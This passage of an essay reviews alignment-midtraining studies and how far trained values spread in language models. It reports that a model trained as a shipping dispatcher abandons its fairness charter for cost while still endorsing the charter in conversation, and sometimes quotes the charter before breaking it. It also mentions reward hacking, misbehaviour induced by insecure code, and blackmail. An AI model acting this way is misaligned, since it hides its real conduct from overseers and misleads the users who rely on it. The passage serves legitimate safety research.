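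Critics can accept all of those results and still object that developers can't predict where a trait will spread or what will remove it, so they can't rely on it where it matters most. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this objection. It uses a fictional shipping business in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest cost. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of ordinary text and synthetic documents about the charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest cost led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

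The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2 percent, with ones in which the dispatcher chose the cheaper crew over the one the charter required. The model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

The 2 percent figure makes the trait look somewhat more fragile than it was. The other 98 percent of assignments fitted both motives equally well, so every example that distinguished them favored cost. Real training data would usually contain some examples that favored the other motive. When Baines and colleagues had 10 percent of the assignments favor the charter and 10 percent favor cost, the trained motive still weakened.

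The spread was limited even without conflicting data. When the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, documents about the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26 to 37 percent in a Gemma model. A developer who needs a particular rule followed would want far more than 53 percent. However, these clauses are specific rules for allocating work, so the result is more a test of whether a model applies details it has read about than of whether a general value spreads.

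Studies disagree on whether the effects of this training last through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution kept their lead throughout a later round of reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues found that charter documents raised charter-following in a Gemma model by 34 percentage points when training on supervised examples followed, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning followed and the model answered without reasoning first. When it did reason, it sometimes quoted the charter and then went against it by choosing the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues also cite a March 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, which found that the effects of such documents tend to disappear during training for reasoning.

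A difference in the rewards may explain part of this. Anthropic's later training rewarded harmlessness, which agrees with the constitution, while the dispatchers could earn their reward without following the charter. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in tasks that encourage it. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and they expect companies to have better methods than the public ones used in their study.

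Later narrow training can undo a model's good behavior, as training on insecure code did in the safety-trained GPT-4o. The quick repair with 120 examples is encouraging for anyone who finds the problem, but it also suggests that a small amount of data can shift broad behavior in either direction.

### Choosing between spread and confinement

A developer can decide whether to confine a trait or encourage it to spread by testing it outside the target domain before any training. The developer writes the trait into a system prompt, samples a few hundred requests from outside that domain, including unusual and high-stakes ones as well as common ones, and has people compare the answers with and without the trait. If the trait makes some of the answers worse, the developer should confine it. If it makes none of them worse and its absence in a new situation would be harmful, the developer should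 try to make it spread.

Honesty about unfinished work passes this test because the user is better off knowing that a model failed, whether it was fixing code, booking a flight or summarizing a contract. The developer would teach this honesty with reasons and varied examples, then measure it on tasks unlike those in training, including some realistic enough that the model is unlikely to recognize them as tests. Later training can remove the trait without changing what the model says about itself, so the developer has to repeat the behavioral tests after every further round of training.

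The company in the first section wants two-sentence answers to legal questions but not to requests for recipes, so it should state the condition in the prompt, use a gate or mix ordinary answers into the training data. The spread of warmth would probably be unwanted too, since warmth can make factual answers less accurate. Kutasov and colleagues likewise consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one jailbreak, but not for blackmail, which they regard as a symptom of a much broader failure.
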